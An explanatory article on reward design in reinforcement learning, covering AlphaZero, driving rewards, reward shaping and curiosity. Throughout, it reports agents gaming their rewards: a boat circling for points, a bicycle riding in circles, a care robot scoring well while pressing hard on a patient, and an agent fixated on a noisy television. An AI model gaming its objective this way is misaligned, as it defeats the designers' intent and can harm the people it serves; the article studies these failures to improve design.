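# Training self-learning AI for ethical and efficient behaviour, not only for winning

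## Why winning a game is an unusually easy goal to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. After the system acts, it receives a number that measures how well it did, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. This method produced programs that surpassed the best human Go players and the strongest chess software, and engineers have since applied it to robots, simulated cars and the language models behind chatbots. In a board game, the number is the result of the game, which is also what the players care about. For almost every other task, someone has to decide how to calculate the number, and there are many ways to get this wrong.

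### Agents, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner an *agent*: a system that observes a situation, acts, and learns from what follows. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and the rule may involve chance (turn left seven times in ten). After every step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which can be positive, negative or zero. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, because a good action may pay off only much later. Usually later rewards count for less:

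G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel three steps down a corridor. Its designers subtract one point for each of the first two steps, to save the battery, and give it ten points for the third, which reaches the parcel. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A robot that never moves gets 0, so the trip is worth making. With γ at 0.3, the same trip returns −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, and the best policy is to stand still. The discount factor is part of the goal, because changing it changes the best policy even when the rewards stay the same.

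OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's introduction to reinforcement learning, gives two reasons to discount future rewards. The intuitive reason is that cash now is better than cash later. The mathematical reason is that an endless sum of rewards may not have a finite value. With a discount factor of 0.9, one point per step forever adds up to ten. Chess and Go don't need discounting. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2026) sets the discount factor γ to 1 for both games and gives a reward of 0 for every position before the end, so only the final result counts.

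A *value function* gives, for each situation, the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. When the robot is one step from the parcel, the value is 10. One step further back it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and at the start it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the same figure as before. Each value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. This relation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

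When the values are unknown, an agent can start from guesses and correct them. Suppose the robot's guess for the middle position is 5. After it makes the trip, the next reward and the next position's value imply 8, so it moves its guess a tenth of the way, to 5.3. Plaat presents this rule, temporal difference learning, as perhaps the best-known way to learn from samples. The agent also has to explore, because it can't discover a better action without trying it. A common method is to take the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random one otherwise, which is harmless in a corridor or on a chessboard.

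### How AlphaZero learns

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Both programs learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of themselves. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a training loop with few parts.

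The system is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before training, the parameters are random, so the system plays randomly.

AlphaZero chooses each move by searching ahead, rather than relying on the network's initial output alone. During training it runs 800 simulations per move. At each position in a simulation, it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely AlphaZero is to play it. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, which is scored as +1 for a win, 0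 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

That result now goes back to every position in the game, and the parameters shift so as to reduce the following quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result and v is the network's prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 for a position and the side to move went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A prediction of −0.9 would have given an error of only 0.01. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards those from the search, π, because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The third term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. After each batch of games, the updated network guides the search in the next batch. This strengthens the search, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

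AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours on thousands of Google's own processors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017 preprint) reports 44 million training games, which is well over a thousand a second. In the final evaluation, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that evaluated positions using handcrafted features. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

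In several of the chess games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Its reward didn't count pieces, so a win after a sacrifice received the same reward as any other win. If a designer had tried to help by adding points for captures, that would have trained it against such moves.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted these moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, and the self-taught program was ahead within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard human corner sequences, but later played previously unknown variations more often.

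### What a game supplies

Although Go is hard to play, it is very easy to specify, and AlphaZero's training relied on that throughout. Its mastery of Go therefore doesn't show that the same method would master easier tasks, such as parking.

In a game, the score is the goal. Checkmate is what winning at chess means, not a rough measure of it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) treats this as the central oddity of games, and it holds even when the play is much messier. Poker hides the opponent's cards, but the program Libratus finished a 20-day competition against four professionals $1.7 million ahead. The video game StarCraft II hides most of the map and can run to thousands of moves. In 2018 the magazine still listed it as a game that AI had not beaten, but Plaat counts it among the breakthroughs. More computing and better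 methods could overcome hidden information and length, and in all of these games it was always clear what counted as success.

The rules are also exact, and the designers can give the system all of them. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of chess, though no chess knowledge in the ordinary sense. It used the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise when a game had finished, and score the result, so no human had to watch.

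Practice also costs nothing except electricity. A copy of AlphaZero lost each decisive game among those 44 million, and no one was harmed. Self-play also provides an opponent that is always exactly as good as the learner. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that when a program discovers any small trick, its opponent immediately uses it against the program.

Finally, a game ends, and everything that matters about it is then known. AlphaZero's developers stopped chess games that reached a maximum length and scored them as draws, which few activities outside games would allow.

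### The same method behind the wheel

A self-driving car is a fair comparison because researchers do train driving policies by self-play, with some success. The magazine proposes that the car should deliver the passenger promptly to the right place, obey all laws, and go about "appropriately weighing the value of human life", but most of the difficulty lies in defining "appropriately". In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) try to list what a full reward would have to include: progress and travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's comfort, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and the climate. The reward has to combine all of these into one number. The people affected disagree about what that number should be, and it may also need to differ between regions because driving customs do. Knox and colleagues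 looked for an established way to measure how well a reward matches those people's interests, and found none.

In practice, designers build a reward by adding up terms. In the simulator that *Pictura* (2026) describes, each car earns reward for reaching waypoints and its destination, and loses some for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red and other infractions. Every term needs a weight, and the weights interact in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose (the figures are invented) that arriving earns 10, running a red light loses 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A car that runs the light and arrives in ten steps gets a return of about 8.1, while a car that waits and arrives in thirty gets about 7.5, so the reward favours running the light. Raising the penalty to 2 fixes this, until the car meets a light that delays its arrival to sixty steps. The designer wanted the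 car always to stop on red, but with either penalty it gets a higher return by running the light whenever the wait is long enough.

Practice is also harder to get outside a game. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, so the practice moves into simulators. This can work very well. Policies trained in one simulator, Gigaflow, covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. But a simulator is only someone's model of traffic, whereas the rules of chess define the game itself, and a policy can only learn about the cyclists and weather that the simulator's makers included.

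Self-play has another problem when used for driving, which is that a policy trained among copies of itself learns to get along with those copies. According to *SPACeR* (2025), policies that maximise reward in this way may drift from human behaviour, act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Moves that no human would have predicted were a sign of strength in Go, but they are dangerous at a junction because the worth of a manoeuvre in traffic depends on what other drivers expect. In chess, the reward is right whoever the opponent is.

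### Two questions about any reward

Two things that go together in a board game can be separate outside games, and most research on shaping what a learning system optimises for concerns one or the other.

A reward can fail to measure what its designers want, as in the red-light example. A better-known case is the agent that learned to circle for points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. Most attempts to make learning systems behave ethically change the reward, on the assumption that the right reward will produce the right behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews the literature up to January 2024 and sorts the work by which part of the learning system it altered. It lists 22 papers that change the reward function, eight that change the policy, and only a handful that change anything else.

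Even a perfect reward does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue what the reward measures, because training only tests behaviour in the situations that come up in training. If the parcel always lay beside the green door while the robot in the corridor was being trained, the robot's rewards would fit "fetch the parcel" and "go to the green door" equally well, and nobody could tell from its record which it had learned. The difference would show once the parcel was put somewhere else. AlphaZero hardly faces this problem, since the games it plays after training have the same board, rules and goal as the games it trained on.

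Whether a goal is practical to learn also depends on how much experience and human attention the learning takes. In chess, a computer scored 44 million games automatically by applying the rules. If a person had needed one minute to judge each game, the scoring would have taken about 84 years without a break. When only people can tell good conduct from bad, a method that needs millions of their judgements is not much use, however well it defines the goal. Designers can train a model on a few judgements to predict others, or look for signals that don't require human judgement. Either way, the AI learns from a substitute for what the designers care about.

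Language used to be a standard example of where this would fail. In 2017 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that AlphaGo Zero's approach would not work for problems like understanding language, which have no clear objective. Developers now routinely train language models by reinforcement learning, and these models are in everyday use. Etzioni underestimated how far the method would reach, but he was right that a conversation has no final score. Developers had to create rewards from people's ratings, other models' judgments, or automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests.

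## Writing a reward function by hand

The most direct way to obtain a reward is for a person to write it as a formula. A *reward function* takes what happened in a step and returns a number. Most hand-written ones are weighted sums, like the driving rewards described earlier:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a *feature*, something the system can measure, such as the distance covered or whether a collision occurred, and each w is the weight of the corresponding feature.

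### From a purpose to a formula

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a three-step procedure for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. Its examples come from driving.

The designer starts by listing everything a trip should achieve and asking why each item matters. Avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both save time, so "minimise time" replaces them. Driving safely and smoothly becomes "minimise collisions" and "minimise passenger discomfort". Each objective then needs an outcome a computer can record, such as the trip's duration in seconds or a satisfaction score from the passenger. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). This is a risky substitute, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist can record a higher peak than one that rolls gently into a cyclist. If an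 agent could game a measure, they recommend using several, so that the agent can satisfy them all only by behaving roughly as the designer wanted.

The second step removes duplicates. If hard braking and sharp steering cause the discomfort, a reward that penalises all three counts the same jolt twice. Shi and Knox draw the outcomes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The designer can leave out an outcome if the chosen features account for all of its direct causes. Each outcome has a weight, such as the difficulty of measuring it, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. However, the reward may end up measuring causes instead of results, and it won't penalise any cause missing from the graph. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives conflicting advice: "Specify how to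 measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

The third step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between invented trips. Suppose the only features are minutes and hard stops. If the person prefers 24 minutes with no hard stop to 20 minutes with one, a hard stop must be worse than four extra minutes. If they also prefer 20 minutes with one hard stop to 30 minutes with none, it must be less bad than ten. The next question would test a value of about seven minutes. Each question cuts the remaining possibilities roughly in half, so the number of questions is on the order of n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ grows with n and with the precision required. No question tests anything that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can never contradict each other, and one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights.

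Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm finds the minimum-cost set, and take the bound on the number of questions from existing optimisation theory. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether non-experts who follow the procedure write better reward functions.

Once the weights are set, the designer trains an agent, watches what it does and revises the reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes this process for an agent that Sony AI trained to play the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent earned reward for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent rather than pass, because following earned that reward without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

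### A reward that looks right

Knox's slides include a task small enough to check by hand, in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid and should reach a goal cell in the shortest average time, with no discounting. Giving the agent −1 for every step it takes to reach the goal is correct, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. Giving it 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step is incorrect, although it looks more helpful, because the return then counts wrong moves instead of time. On an open grid, a designer would see nothing wrong, because an agent trained on this second reward would still take a shortest path.

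Knox asks what happens if the goal moves. In a corridor of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end, a designer might give a reward of 0 for every move right and −1 for every move left. If someone then moves the goal to the left-hand end without changing the rewards, walking to it from the middle cell returns −2. Walking right and then pushing against the end wall forever returns 0, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A reward of −1 for every step would still be correct, because walking to the goal would return −2 while the return from staying away would keep falling. The designer could work out which moves lead towards the goal each time it moves, but that requires knowing the route in every layout, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

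A designer can catch some of these mistakes before training by comparing two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. Knox compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. If the reward is +1 for each of the four stretches the car covers before crashing and −1 for the crash, the total is 3 for the car that crashes and 0 for the parked car. Knox reports that seven of the nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash the higher total.

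A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favour bad behaviour. Suppose arriving is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than parking. This reward favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

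### How experts write rewards in practice

Few designers work this methodically. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had done the same for their most recent reward.

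They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct choice was 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

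When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards encoded the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant whose reward failed gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because drinking earns 0.3 a step and the walk to the food risks −1 a step if thirst returns on the way. The numbers look reasonable as ratings of how good each state is, and most participants (83%) chose rewards this way, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

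Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm. Of 22 participants, 15 rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031. The participants' own settings may have suited their final choices better, since Booth and colleagues tested only with standard ones. But in their simulations, too, how well a reward worked depended on the training setup. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results come from one toy task, but there is no obvious reason why a more complicated one would be easier.

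*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested a way to handle such errors. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, such as a new type of terrain, the agent acts cautiously.

### Taking ethical values from existing models

Ethical weights are even harder to justify. For example, a programmer who penalises a medical drone for arriving a minute late may have no good reason to choose 10 points over 50. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, tried replacing such guesses with mathematical models that specialists already use. They simulated three drones, each on five grids of 20 by 20 cells. On each grid they compared one reward computed from a model with five set by hand, for a total of 90 runs.

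| Drone's task | Best hand-set reward | Modelled reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid in a disaster area | 10 for a badly hit area, 100 for arriving, −1 otherwise | Predicted deaths × people affected × cost of damage | The model beat the hand-set average for total damage relieved on 4 grids of 5, but some hand-set rewards beat the model |
| Cross a game reserve | −50 for scaring animals away, 10 for arriving | Predator and prey numbers with the drone, compared with numbers without it | The model's routes disturbed no wildlife on any grid; hand-set rewards did significantly worse |
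| Carry a defibrillator to a patient | −1 per step | Expected survival rate | The model equalled the best hand-set reward |

The survival model gives a rate of 0.549 × t^(−0.584) after t minutes, which is about 37% at two minutes, 21% at five and 14% at ten. A flat penalty is the same at every step, even though the early minutes matter most. On these grids that made no difference, because the shortest route is best either way.

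The comparison favours the modelled rewards, because Rigley and colleagues largely scored the agents on the same quantities those rewards contained. Even so, some hand-set rewards did better in the disaster case. Rigley and colleagues also acknowledge that a single programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards. The wildlife result is the most persuasive, because the ecological model put the harm in different places from the programmer's rule.

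But models don't remove the ethical choices. Rigley and colleagues still manually set a reward of 50 for arriving. They also chose to multiply deaths by the cost of damage, so if two places have the same predicted deaths and number of people affected, the one with costlier damage has the stronger claim to aid.

### What a single number cannot express

All these methods assume that one number can hold everything the designer wants. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed this as the *reward hypothesis*: any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. An ordinary reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent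 those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not allowed.
- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
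- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Under these conditions, the value of a step t followed by a history h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which has the same form as the Bellman equation.

Some reasonable goals fail the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness excludes anyone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service that runs at most one red light per hundred trips. Plan A takes 30 minutes and runs no red lights, while plan B takes 20 minutes and runs two per hundred trips, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm uses plan C for half of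 its trips, and C takes 40 minutes and runs no red lights. Using A for the other half gives an average of 35 minutes and no red lights. Using B instead gives an average of 30 minutes and one red light per hundred trips, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. No fixed weights for minutes and red lights can produce that switch. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single number, and against treating methods with several separate rewards as tools for special cases.

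*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example, in which an agent on a grid must choose any direction and always move that way. Four policies do this, and a suitable reward would have to make those four better than all others. But if "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then north and east are equally good moves in every cell, so zigzagging between them is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the same reasoning to show that no ordinary reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

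A reward can express the direction task if it can also depend on the previous move. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm for finite environments that the designer knows exactly, which finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them. These limits don't explain the failures in the food-and-water study, where a correct reward existed and half of the participants failed to find it.

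### Rewards written by language models

A language model can take over the trial and error. In Eureka (2024), the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions in code. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy did best, and gives the model statistics on how each of its terms changed during training, which the model uses to write a revised version. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which a robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the initial checks. After a million training steps each, the best gave an 89% success rate and the worst gave 0%.

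Rewards found this way typically score far higher than human-written ones, and researchers have proposed many refinements. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organise the attempts as a search tree, much as AlphaZero searches through moves, and report strong results on 17 control tasks. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), the model in earlier systems is told how training turned out but has to guess which incentive caused a failure. The paper proposes measuring the incentives directly.

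Few of the refinements matter much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve, a 2025 method, did best on three of four groups of tasks, and the other five methods performed similarly. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, and those were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the model. Extra rounds produced smaller and smaller improvements, probably because the models mostly adjusted the reward function's weights, as human designers do.

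Some policies also scored well while behaving badly. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two human raters, who had both co-written the study, judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Watching videos of the robot wouldn't reliably reveal this problem, because force is hard to see. On the care tasks, the raters' judgements of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark scores, at 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm.

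## Speeding up learning without changing the goal

Nearly every participant in the food-and-water study added rewards to guide the agent, although a simpler reward was correct. Designers add such rewards, for progress along the way, because an agent can take a very long time to learn from a reward that measures only the result, even though that kind is often the easiest to get right. The agent then maximises the added rewards as well, and finishing the task may not be the best way to collect them.

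### Why a late reward slows learning

Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it is the same at almost every step, as it is in chess. An untrained agent acts more or less randomly, and until it happens to reach the goal, it has no evidence that any action is better than another. If reaching the goal requires 20 correct choices between left and right, a random agent gets there about once in a million attempts.

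The first success doesn't help much either. Suppose the robot in the corridor starts with all its value guesses at 0 and corrects them by a tenth after each step. The ten points for the parcel change its guess for the last position on the first trip, for the middle position on the second, and for the start only on the third. At that rate, a task with 20,000 steps would need 20,000 successful trips before the reward affected the first choice. Some methods pass the reward back to many recent actions at once, but then good and bad actions both get credit. In an example from Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an agent turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, then falls over, and the penalty doesn't show which turn was the mistake.

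The video game Dota 2 has this problem on a large scale. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base over about 45 minutes, and each of OpenAI's agents made about 20,000 decisions per game. With a discount factor of 0.9997, a win 20,000 decisions away is worth about a four-hundredth of an immediate one. OpenAI therefore added rewards for things human players consider good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 5 points for winning, −1 for dying, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 for destroying an enemy barracks. All except the points for winning shrink as the game goes on, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes is worth about 1.3 points.

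OpenAI (2018) tested the effect of the extra rewards on an earlier bot that played one against one. Rewarded only for winning or losing, the bot trained about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through. It reached the level of semi-professional players, with a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. Berner and colleagues later ran a small version of the experiment with teams of five. The agents trained only on wins and losses reached 155 on a different scale, where random play rates 0 and the team that beat the world champions rates 254. This was enough to beat a hand-programmed opponent consistently. They played the opening worse than agents with the extra rewards but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, as one would expect if agents rewarded only for the result learn the last moves first.

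Neither experiment shows that the extra rewards are strictly necessary. In the second, the reward was not the only difference, because the agents trained on wins alone also used a higher discount factor (0.99996). But needing ten times as much training is a serious drawback when a run takes ten months, as it did for the final Dota 2 system.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20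 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

The mistake can occur with only two positions. Suppose an agent starts at A, can move between A and B, and can reach the goal from B. Each move between A and B loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the goal returns −1 + 100 = 99, while each lap from A to B and back loses 2 points. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from A to B, because that move leads toward the goal. The straight route now returns 102, but a lap earns 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that does 100 laps before finishing gets 202, and each extra lap adds another point.

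A small enough bonus would remove the incentive for the laps here, but the designer would have to work out how small. In a more complicated environment, that means checking every possible loop.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never causes this problem. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a rough estimate of how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

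F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better situation earns a bonus, and going back costs the agent that bonus. The formula works because almost everything cancels when the bonuses are added up. Over a series of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel in the same way, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and the discounted potential of the final situation. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, provided the potentials stay within some limit.

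Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, so the ranking of the policies and the gaps between them don't change. Klassen's slides derive the same result from the Bellman equation. The value of every action in situation s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same.

In the two-position example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(goal) = 0. The agent still gets an early bonus of 3 for moving from A to B, but it loses 3 when it moves back to A or takes the final step from B to the goal.

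| Route from A | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for each move to B | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 99 | 102 | 99 |
| One lap, then the goal | 97 | 103 | 97 |
| 100 laps, then the goal | −101 | 202 | −101 |

The γ in the formula matters when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The move to B then earns 3, and the move back one step later loses 3, discounted to 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 from the lap. With the correct formula, the move to B earns 2.7 and the move back loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the two cancel exactly.

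Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added bonus is safe if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. For any other kind, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. With the safe kind, even a chess program could earn points for captures without being discouraged from making sacrifices. If Φ is the program's lead in pieces and drops to zero when the game ends, each capture earns points immediately, but those points are gone from the total by the end.

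### What the guarantee does not cover

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including any errors in it. If a driving reward favours running red lights, adding a potential won't change that. To correct the goal, a designer has to change the reward itself.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the agent's initial value guesses. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and the agent has to unlearn it where it is wrong. The best potential would be the true value function, since the best action would then earn 0 and every other action less. But a designer who knew the true values would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In one test,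 an agent had to cross a grid on which moves went as intended about 80% of the time, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell ten moves from the goal has a potential of −12.5.

Even using the true values as the potential doesn't always help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent's initial guess for every action was 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. When the guesses were all 1 or all −1, it had still not converged after 100,000 steps. If the guesses are too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it has to try all the others. If they are too low, it may keep repeating the first mediocre action it finds.

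Small improvements can also earn a penalty. With γ at 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 receives 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. Müller and Kudenko shift the potentials by a constant to reduce such mismatches, but the shift can't apply to final situations, where the potential must be zero, including the last step of a training run that stops at a time limit. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero there in the two-position example, an agent that stands at B when time runs out keeps 3 points for being there.

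Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI's Dota 2 reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that the theorem's guarantees don't apply. For example, an agent that earned reward for picking up gold kept that reward after losing the gold. Their evidence that the extra rewards hadn't undermined the goal of winning was that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. Designers rarely have such a clear check outside games.

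### Curiosity and the noisy television

Shaping requires someone to know roughly where the goal is. When nobody does, designers can reward the agent for exploring. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a method in which a second network predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction. As a place becomes familiar and predictable, the agent stops earning reward there and moves on to new ones.

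Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with curiosity as their only reward. In the best-known version, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari video games, although they never saw the score. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive. But in a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. Workplaces such as warehouses and hospitals are not designed this way.

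The best-known failure of curiosity involves a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so its prediction error stays high and it can keep collecting reward indefinitely. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control into a maze and found that it slowed learning drastically. A curiosity bonus normally fades as the agent learns, so the original goal ends up guiding its behaviour. The bonus for watching static never fades, and later deductions don't cancel it as they would a potential-based bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies the behaviour as reward hacking.

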